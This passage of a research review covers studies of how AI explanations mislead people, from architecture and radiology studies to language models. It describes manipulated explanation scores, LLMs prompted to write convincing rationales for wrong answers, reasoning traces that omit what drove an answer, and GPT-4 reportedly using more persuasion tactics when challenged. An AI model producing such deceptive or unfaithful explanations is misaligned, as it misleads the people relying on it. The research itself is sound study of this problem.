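The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Spitzer and colleagues write that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but the 9.2-percentage-point gap between the two explanation groups, about half a photograph per person, was not significant (p = 0.085). People given incorrect explanations still scored 11.2 points higher than on a test at the start, compared with 13.7 points higher for people given correct ones.

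The descriptions provide better evidence. People given incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than people given only answers. They could still often recognise an Art Deco building, but they understood less about what makes it Art Deco. That would matter most to people who teach the subject or have to justify a decision to others.

### Explanations tuned to steer decisions

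Bauer and colleagues warn, though they did not test it, that someone could exploit these effects on purpose. A deceiver could present a connection that doesn't exist, such as one between gender and performance at work. Recruiters who already believed in that connection would feel vindicated and might apply it to other jobs. The wider an explanation's influence, the more a deceiver stands to gain from manipulating it.

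In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether adjusted explanations can steer people. Each of their 1,189 participants did one of four tasks: predicting people's income, predicting whether defendants would reoffend, spotting biased text or spotting toxic text. Everyone who saw a given case got the same AI recommendation. Some saw ordinary LIME or SHAP scores with it, while others saw scores that the researchers had adjusted using a model of how earlier participants had responded to explanations. The adjusted scores still supported the recommendation, but they did not describe how the AI had reached it.

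One set of adjusted explanations was meant to make decisions less fair, for example by leading people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In three of the four tasks, these explanations made participants' errors significantly more unequal between groups. The evidence was weaker in the fourth, the toxic-text task (p < 0.1). Li and Yin looked at two kinds of error, wrongly answering yes and wrongly answering no, and report an effect on only one of them in each task. Still, three significant results out of eight comparisons are far more than chance would normally produce.

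Another set of explanations was meant to help people follow the AI when it was probably right and overrule it when it was probably wrong. People's accuracy rose significantly in every task except spotting toxic text, where they were already right more than 80% of the time. A deployer that judged these explanations only by whether they improved decisions would approve of them, even though they gave users a false account of the AI's reasons.

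Participants rated the adjusted explanations about as highly as the ordinary ones for transparency, usefulness and trust. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. That is plausible, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with, and the survey didn't ask whether anything looked suspicious. Either way, a company could not rely on user satisfaction surveys to reveal that someone had manipulated its explanations. Li and Yin urge organisations to protect their records of how people respond to AI advice, since others could use them for this kind of manipulation.

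### Do people read the explanations?

An explanation can only direct people to the wrong facts if they look at it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many people barely look at explanations. They analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Some got no explanation, while the others got the same information about which facts had mattered, shown as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

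The researchers gave some participants one explanation with a hidden instruction to choose the answer that went against the AI. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

The 87% probably overstates how inattentive people were. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where every participant's first answer already agreed with the AI, and people spent only about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues admit they hid the instruction too well. Some participants may also have read it and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The fast participants weren't careless about the task either. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because hard cases take longer.

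The format made a large difference even though the information was the same. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, the odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text. Both estimates are very uncertain, with plausible values from about 1 to 21 for the chart and 2 to 22 for text. Highlights had no significant effect.

Text explanations were persuasive but did not help inexperienced users tell good advice from bad. Participants with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. For those with some experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

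These results make it harder to claim that an explanation diverted someone's attention, because a long explanation may persuade people just by being there and looking thorough, whatever reasons it contains. To show that the content matters, researchers have to change it while keeping the format the same. Spitzer and colleagues did this with their correct and incorrect explanations, and Li and Yin did it with their adjusted scores. People's decisions changed in both cases, so at least some participants must have taken in the content. They may not have needed to read closely. In the lending game, players saw 20 sets of bars, and a glance at each would have been enough to learn that competitiveness counted against a stranger.

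A deployer could also exploit people's tendency to read explanations less when they agree with the AI. An applicant who is refused a loan has good reason to study the lender's letter, but one who gets the loan she expected may not read why her interest rate is high, even if the lender explains it fully.

### Measured and inferred attention

Most of these studies recorded what people decided or believed and inferred from that what they had noticed or considered important, without measuring attention.

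| Experiment | What the researchers recorded | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices | Price estimates | Whether people noticed the odd layout |
| Lending game | Decisions to lend | How much weight each trait had |
| Property professionals | Beliefs stated before and after | How far explanations had changed those beliefs |
| Adjusted explanations | Decisions and ratings | Whether people noticed anything wrong |
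| Student predictions | Time taken and responses to a hidden instruction | Whether people read the explanation |

Eye-tracking measures attention more directly. Rollwagen and colleagues used it with hospital staff, and *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) used it with analysts who judge whether crimes are connected. The analysts looked most at two of the five features that contributed most to the AI's score, the two they knew best.

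But people can look at a fact and then ignore it, so a convincing case that an explanation diverted attention would need both gaze data, to show what people looked at, and their choices, to show what affected the decision. Collecting both is difficult because people may read more carefully when they know their eyes are being tracked. Spillner and colleagues had not solved this problem.

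## Marked regions on medical images

Radiology is one of the few fields in which researchers have recorded both where people look and what they then decide. Radiologists search images for signs of disease, and software increasingly marks the places it scores as suspicious. If a mark draws a radiologist's eyes away from an unmarked tumour, an eye tracker can record that movement.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software outlines places that may contain disease, and these outlines are its output. A heat map looks much like them on a screen, but it is a post-hoc explanation that shows which parts of the image influenced a model's answer. Most of the eye-tracking experiments used outlines or boxes, so their results apply to heat maps only if readers treat both kinds of mark in the same way.

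### What a mark leaves out

Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps, uses the last layers of an image-recognition network. These layers contain coarse grids, each recording where one learned pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score for an answer, such as "pneumonia", would rise if the grid's values rose. It then adds up the weighted grids, drops any negative totals and lays the rest over the image as colour.

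After this addition, nobody can tell from the colours which pattern produced them. A bright patch over the left lung could come from a pattern typical of pneumonia or from the edge of a pacemaker. An area without colour is just as ambiguous. It may be healthy, it may contain evidence against the answer, or it may show a disease that the model never learned to detect. Software that looks for lung nodules will not mark a broken rib. A heat map "indicates where, not why", as the Milan breast radiologist Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

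A mark can also be in the right place when the AI's answer is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with incorrect AI answers. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to work out how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch local errors, but did not help them judge how the AI had arrived at its overall classification.

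### Searching with computer-aided detection

Cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of screening cases, and people miss a large proportion of targets this rare, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Computer-aided detection should help with this search, unless readers stop looking after checking the regions it marks.

In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked the eyes of 47 untrained people as they searched for a target hidden in visual noise. For some participants, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In one experiment, the marks showed where the target might be. They improved performance overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than equivalent targets in searches without CAD (p < 0.001).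 In the other experiment, CAD gave information about what an object was instead of where to look. It neither improved performance nor significantly increased misses of unmarked targets.

People with CAD looked at a smaller share of the search area in both experiments, but they missed significantly more unmarked targets in only one. A narrower search therefore doesn't by itself show that the marks did harm.

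Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, also found that marks helped with marked targets and made no significant difference to unmarked ones (p = 0.382). Their participants apparently searched once before CAD became available, which may have protected them. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reported that CAD drew readers' attention to polyps sooner on real colon scans but also made them take longer.

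American breast clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) on a large scale, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane thinks part of the reason was how radiologists read mammograms with it.

### Explanations of wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

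The clinicians assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points |
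|---|---|
| Sound model, predictions only | +2.9 |
| Sound model, predictions and explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, predictions and explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so they did little to help clinicians notice the bias. They did not cause the harm either, since the biased predictions did at least as much harm without them.

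The journal *Radiology* published a comparison of two types of explanation in 2024. In the study, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI called ChestAId. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the advice. The others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both types of explanation, so neither came from a real model.

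| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians when the advice was right, but made no significant difference to their accuracy when it was wrong. The researchers also measured "simple trust", which combines how much physicians agreed with the advice and how quickly they did so. Simple trust was higher with boxes, even when the advice was wrong. But physicians given wrong advice made errors about equally often with and without boxes, so the difference in trust probably reflects speed more than agreement.

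One X-ray showed a broken rib, but the AI told some physicians that it showed a lung nodule. Only 8 of those 58 physicians diagnosed the fracture, compared with 87 of the 161 who got the right advice. The wrong advice seems to have diverted physicians from the fracture, but the boxes do not seem to be responsible. Among those who got the wrong advice, 6 of the 27 shown boxes diagnosed the fracture, compared with 2 of the 31 shown the typical example. Everyone in the experiment got an explanation, so it cannot show what effect the wrong advice would have had without one.

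### Where radiologists look

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 breast radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read with and without a commercial AI system that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

The AI made the radiologists more accurate. The chance that a radiologist would rate a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one rose from 93% to 97%. Reading time did not change significantly. The radiologists spent longer looking at the lesions (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4), while the share of the breast they looked at fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, though they also wrote that radiologists "examined the images less comprehensively"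 (as quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). Searching less of the breast does no harm if the AI has marked the right place. It could do harm when the AI misses a cancer, but the overall accuracy figures do not separate these cases from the rest.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with it. The researchers included many cases that the AI got wrong. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. On these cases, readers also made fewer fixations, the pauses in which the eye takes in detail (0.47 per second without AI and 0.44 with it).

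Pesapane takes this as evidence that the search narrowed, but the data are less clear. Fixations per second fell by only about 6%, and this measure does not show which parts of the breast went unexamined. Fixations also became slightly shorter, but the study's abstract reports this for the AI's false alarms, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers.

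Readers may also have caught fewer of the cancers that the AI missed because they became more reluctant to flag anyone, even if they searched just as thoroughly. With AI, they flagged fewer healthy women too. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The AI's scores may have encouraged this reluctance. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed three marks with low scores of 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two. More marks also gave readers more to take in, like the extra numbers in the apartment experiments. The median reading time was 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none.

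In another experiment, marks led radiologists to search more. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, first with simulated AI boxes and then without them. When a box correctly marked a nodule, they looked there 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than without the box.

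Those gaze results cover only X-rays with correctly placed boxes. Another 12 X-rays contained a nodule but had no box that could draw attention away from it. One radiologist found 8 of these nodules without AI but only 2 in the session with boxes, while the other two found slightly more with boxes (8 instead of 7, and 7 instead of 5). The radiologist who did worse went along with the simulated AI on 94.6% of all the X-rays, which suggests that this person relied on the boxes to decide whether there was anything to find.

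*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) reused gaze recordings from five radiologists and three trainees to train image models. In the recordings, AI was associated with a narrower search. The area around a reader's fixations made up 20.6% of a chest X-ray without AI and 10.3% with it.

| Study | Share of the area viewed without AI | With AI | Which reading came later |
|---|---|---|---|
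| Gommers and colleagues (breast) | 11.1% | 9.5% | Not stated in the abstract |
| Matsumoto and colleagues (lungs, range of three readers' medians) | 46.8% to 68.0% | 52.9% to 85.5% | Without AI |
| Kittisut and colleagues (whole X-ray) | 20.6% | 10.3% | With AI |

In the last two studies in the table, readers were less thorough in the later reading. Taib and colleagues' readers also made fewer fixations in the later round, with AI. Familiarity with the images could therefore explain part of the change in all three studies. It could also partly explain why boxes seemed to widen the search in one study while AI seemed to narrow it in another. Kittisut and colleagues' readers had seen each X-ray up to five times before the AI appeared, and its output was beside the X-ray, which gave them something else to look at.

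The narrower search did not lead to many mistakes. *Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format*, a study of COVID X-rays with the same mix of readers, found that most decisions stayed the same whichever form of AI output the readers saw. Fewer than 1% changed for the worse and about 1% for the better.

AI marks may disrupt trainees' searches more than experts'. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues compared six trainees with six experts before, during and after they used AI marks. They divided each X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid, recorded the order in which a reader visited the squares, and counted how many edits would turn one sequence into another. The trainees' search became less systematic with AI and remained so afterwards, while the experts' did not change significantly. An irregular search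 is not necessarily worse, but a trainee who never develops a routine may have little to fall back on when the AI misses something.

### Separating diversion from trust

*Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* explains that radiologists can miss a disease because they never look at the affected area, or because they look at it and fail to recognise what is there. If marked regions divert attention from the rest of the image, radiologists should miss more disease in areas they never looked at. But a radiologist who trusts the AI may also stop searching early, so gaze records alone cannot distinguish diversion from trust.

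Trusting an AI can make radiologists much less accurate even when no regions of the image are marked. Their accuracy on mammograms dropped sharply when they were given incorrect categories that supposedly came from an AI, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). To measure the effect of the marks themselves, researchers need a comparison group that gets the AI's answer without them.

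AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study led by Pesapane in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heat maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw a shifted recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heat map and 17.8% with one.

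That is a large benefit, but the heat maps always came last, after two earlier readings of the same images. The errors were also artificial. If the heat maps still reflected the model's original answer, they may have contradicted the altered recommendation and so revealed the error. When a model makes a real mistake, its heat map may fit that mistake.

Other comparisons found smaller effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found that explanations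 improved performance, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made it worse.

A direct test of whether marks divert readers' attention would use scans with two abnormalities, only one of which the AI reports. Researchers would randomly assign readers to work alone, with the AI's answer, or with the answer and a mark on the reported abnormality. Suppose readers find the unreported abnormality 70% of the time alone, 60% with the answer, and 45% with both the answer and the mark. The answer then accounts for a loss of 10 percentage points and the mark for another 15. Gaze records would show whether the extra misses came from readers who never looked at the unmarked abnormality.

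Even then, some readers might have skipped the rest of the scan because they assumed that unmarked areas were healthy. Another group could get the same mark but be told clearly that the software had not examined the rest of the scan. If these readers still searched the unmarked areas less than readers who got no mark, misplaced trust in the AI would be an unlikely explanation.

The COVID study came close to this design, since it recorded gaze and compared heat maps with a one-word answer, but it asked about only one disease. Jabbour and colleagues included a group that saw only the AI's answer, but they didn't record gaze. Taib and colleagues recorded both gaze and missed cancers, but they had no group that saw the AI's answer without marks.

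What a hospital should do depends on whether the problem is diversion or misplaced trust. Hiding the marks until a radiologist has searched the image would address diversion, and Pesapane recommends that radiologists form an opinion before opening the AI's output. Misplaced trust may also require training them on the kinds of error the AI makes.

Testing this under real screening conditions would take a very large study. If 1% of the women screened have cancer and the AI misses a fifth of those cancers, a reader will encounter one missed cancer in every 500 examinations. Researchers therefore use test sets with a much higher proportion of cancers, such as the half that Gommers and colleagues used. But a reader who expects cancer in every second case may search an unmarked area more carefully than one who has not seen a cancer all week.

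## Fluent reasons for wrong answers from language models

The colours of a heat map come from values inside the network that processed the scan. A chatbot's reasons need not reflect how it reached its answer, and they can be clear, detailed and well organised even when the answer is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues paired right answers about architecture with wrong reasons. Most experiments on language models instead pair wrong answers with convincing reasons and measure how many people accept the answers.

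### Why a rationale is a new text

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to follow the text so far. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model runs the same kind of calculation on a longer text that now includes the answer and the question. The resulting explanation need not describe the calculations that produced the answer, and a model can just as easily justify an answer it never gave.

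By 2024, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues had shown in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* that language models given only a problem and a proposed answer can write a convincing explanation for the answer, even when it is wrong. They call making a wrong answer look right "adversarial helpfulness", and found that such explanations misled both people and language models acting as judges. The persuasion strategies they list include expressing high confidence, citing only supporting evidence, and praising an answer's advantages without showing that it is the only correct one.

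Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and they generate the answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can affect the answer. But the trace may omit something that affected the answer more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two early tests of stated reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the question, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, it didn't need that half. They found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied between tasks.

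For some problems, engineers can guarantee the connection between a model's stated reasoning and its answer. Young also describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a computer program, and running the program gives the answer. People can read the program to see where the answer came from. This works for arithmetic and logic, but not for a question such as whether a news headline is true.

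### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how AI explanations affect people's beliefs. In it, 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their rating. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason for it.

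The reasons came from GPT-3, which was the most advanced model available when the researchers ran the experiment but is several generations behind today's chatbots. To get a deceptive explanation, they gave GPT-3 a true headline followed by "This is FALSE because", or a false one followed by "This is TRUE because", and let it finish the sentence. The researchers supplied the verdict, and GPT-3 only wrote reasons to fit it.

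A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

The paper's title comes from a different comparison. People changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points more for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive, because someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison. Comparing deceptive explanations with wrong verdicts without explanations is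 fairer, because both push people in the same direction.

Danry and colleagues also examined whether the explanations were logically valid, meaning that their truth would guarantee the verdict. Suppose a headline says that a bridge collapsed last week. The explanation "This is false because the city demolished that bridge in 1998" is valid, even if the demolition never happened. "This is false because newspapers often exaggerate" is invalid, because the bridge could have collapsed even if newspapers often exaggerate.

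People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanations were logically invalid than when they were valid (p = 0.02). That difference is roughly as large as the average increase in belief that deceptive explanations had produced. For true headlines, invalid logic made no significant difference (p = 0.13). Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a logical argument to accept something false, but can come to doubt something true without one.

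Teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, as has been recommended, would help only with some deceptive explanations, because a logical argument can start from an invented fact. General thinking skills may not help much either. People who scored well on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were not significantly less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation, although a convincing explanation may itself have made them feel knowledgeable.

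### Making a wrong answer look like expert advice

A later experiment, reported in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), used a newer model and varied how the model presented its reasons. The 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with the AI's answers and explanations. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based each rating on.

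The explanations came from Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. The researchers told it which kind of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout to use. They then had another language model rate the explanations and removed the least trustworthy ones, as a real deceiver might. They measured success with what they call the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust in a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation − average trust in a right answer with an ordinary one

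In about 65% of cases, participants said they had based their trust on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59).

This near-tie is partly due to which cases the comparison includes. A participant who recognised a wrong answer from what she already knew would probably say she had relied on her own knowledge, which would exclude that case from the comparison. When people did say this, their trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. When cases were not separated by what people had relied on, right answers got 0.37 points more trust than wrong ones (p < 0.001), so participants noticed some of the errors. Still, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

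Fan and colleagues conclude that people kept the most trust in wrong answers when the explanations resembled expert advice, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. Their ranking of combinations of explanation features supports the point about citations and statistics, which appear in four of the ten most trusted combinations and none of the ten least trusted. The most trusted combination used them with a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and with it people trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones.

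The ranking is weaker evidence for a neutral tone, which appears in six of the ten most trusted combinations and six of the ten least trusted. But when the researchers compared tones within each subject, neutral explanations generally did better than flattering or emotional ones. Equations and proofs appear in all ten of the least trusted combinations and five of the ten most trusted, so they may help only in subjects that need them.

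The type of question made a large difference:

| Questions | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions in any subject | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

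On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. Fan and colleagues think people are most easily misled in subjects that depend on facts, where an explanation can sound authoritative, and less easily misled where they can follow the reasoning. This fits the results for medicine and mathematics but not for history, which also depends on facts, because people were good at spotting wrong answers about history. They may have known more history than medicine.

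Age and education were also associated with how well people told right answers from wrong ones. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones. The difference was 1.07 points among people aged 65 and over, though that group was small. It was 0.19 points among people without a degree and 0.56 among those with a bachelor's degree.

The experiment had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so it shows which explanations people trusted but not how much they would have trusted the answers alone.

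### Deception that follows good practice

According to research, people prefer explanations that are selective and conversational and that contrast one option with another, and they have little interest in probabilities. Designers of honest explanations often follow this research, but *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) argues that a deceiver can use it too.

Researchers showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time. Participants chose a route, saw an AI recommend one that was typically longer, and chose again. In the imagined scenario, a shop owner pays for an assistant that sends drivers past the shop. The researchers tested four kinds of explanation, and then a plain recommendation that followed their own guidelines for avoiding deception.

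| What participants saw | How often they changed their route |
|---|---|
| A long, truthful text about distance, terrain and traffic lights that added nothing useful | More than 43% |
| A comparison of the recommended route with slower ones only | More than 43% |
| General formulas relating time, distance and speed | 15% |
| Flattery about the user's refined taste | 18% |
| A table of routes ranked by speed, with a recommendation but no explanation | 10.7% |

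The comparison with slower routes is selective disclosure, because it leaves out the faster ones. The long text was entirely truthful, but it worked equally well by giving users too much information. Both were much more effective than flattery, which users can more easily recognise as an attempt to influence them.

Masters and colleagues emphasise that 88% of participants changed their minds at least once, but each participant had several chances to do so, so the rates in the table are more informative. The plain recommendation also differed from the others in several ways, so its low rate does not show which guidelines mattered. Still, wordy or one-sided explanations often led participants to change their route, even though they could see the travel times throughout. Afterwards, 78% chose one of the two most misleading assistants when asked which they would install in their car.

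### One side or both sides

Chatbot users usually don't know whether an answer is right, so an explanation should help them find out. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested whether explanations do this, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

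The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers randomly assigned 125 people to five groups. One group saw only the answer, and another also saw R1's full reasoning trace. The other three groups saw the answer with a text by other models, which was either a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that gave the case for and against it.

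The study defines the false-trust rate as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false-trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Someone who accepts six answers, two of them wrong, has a false-trust rate of 33%, while someone who accepts all eight, four of them wrong, has a rate of 50%.

| What participants saw | False-trust rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments overall |
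|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the paper's own figures, the false-trust rate was highest for people who saw the answer alone, although the paper says that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation. The one-sided explanation had the highest rate among the four kinds of explanation and led people to accept the largest number of wrong answers. Its rate was still lower than with no explanation because it also led people to accept many more right answers.

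The same model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations, so the main difference was whether the text included the case against the answer. People who read the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers 11.1 percentage points less often than those who read the one-sided explanation. But they also accepted right answers 6.3 points less often, so more than half of the reduction could be general caution instead of better judgment. Adding a group that reads the one-sided explanation with a simple warning that the answer might be wrong would help separate these two effects.

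The difference could also be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. If the two explanations worked equally well, a gap of at least 11 points in either direction would appear about 12% of the time, even generously assuming that each person's judgments are independent of each other.

Participants rated the one-sided explanation helpful in 83% of cases, even though another model had produced the answer. Those who found the full trace helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half the answers in the study were right.

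A dishonest deployer could still mislead people with a two-sided explanation by including a weak objection and answering it in the next sentence. The misleading route comparison also mentioned alternatives, but only bad ones. A two-sided explanation is useful only if it includes the strongest reason to doubt the answer.

### Persuasion without better decisions

Other studies have found that explanations make people follow an AI more without helping them notice its mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed the AI more overall, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones, and their average accuracy did not improve.

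iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar result from people who screened real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. An AI's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding written explanations made them follow the recommendations more, but did not improve the decisions, and they became less likely to challenge the AI when it was wrong.

Asking the chatbot to defend its answer may not help either. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check the output of GPT-4, a 2023 model. The harder they pushed back, the more persuasion tactics GPT-4's replies contained. Walsh advises checking answers outside the chat.

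Information that exposes a wrong answer does seem to help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones, according to the summary in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. This fits Danry and colleagues' finding that invalid logic weakened belief in false headlines. But better models write more consistent text, so readers may get fewer of these clues even when the answer is wrong.

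### The "Persuasion Paradox" and its revision

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with university students. The first version, from April 2026, reported a "Persuasion Paradox". The revised version, available by August, concludes more cautiously that no single form of AI support works best for every task, which makes the case against written explanations look weaker than it did in April.

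In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They gave an answer, which they could change after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heat map.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
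| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not improve their accuracy. The revised paper still includes this part of the evidence for a paradox, though it comes from a small group.

In the second experiment, 100 students worked on similar puzzles, with or without an AI that was right on six out of ten. The experiment measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a student rejected and replaced with the right one. This is harder than noticing a mistake, because the student also has to solve the puzzle. Students who saw a written rationale recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer recovered from 37.5%.

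The first version reported the difference in error recovery as significant. In the revision, the test across all four groups with AI support gives p = 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05. This result is too weak to establish that rationales make errors harder to correct, but it does not show that they are harmless. With 20 students per group and four wrong answers per student, the percentages correspond to 13 and 30 corrected errors out of 80.

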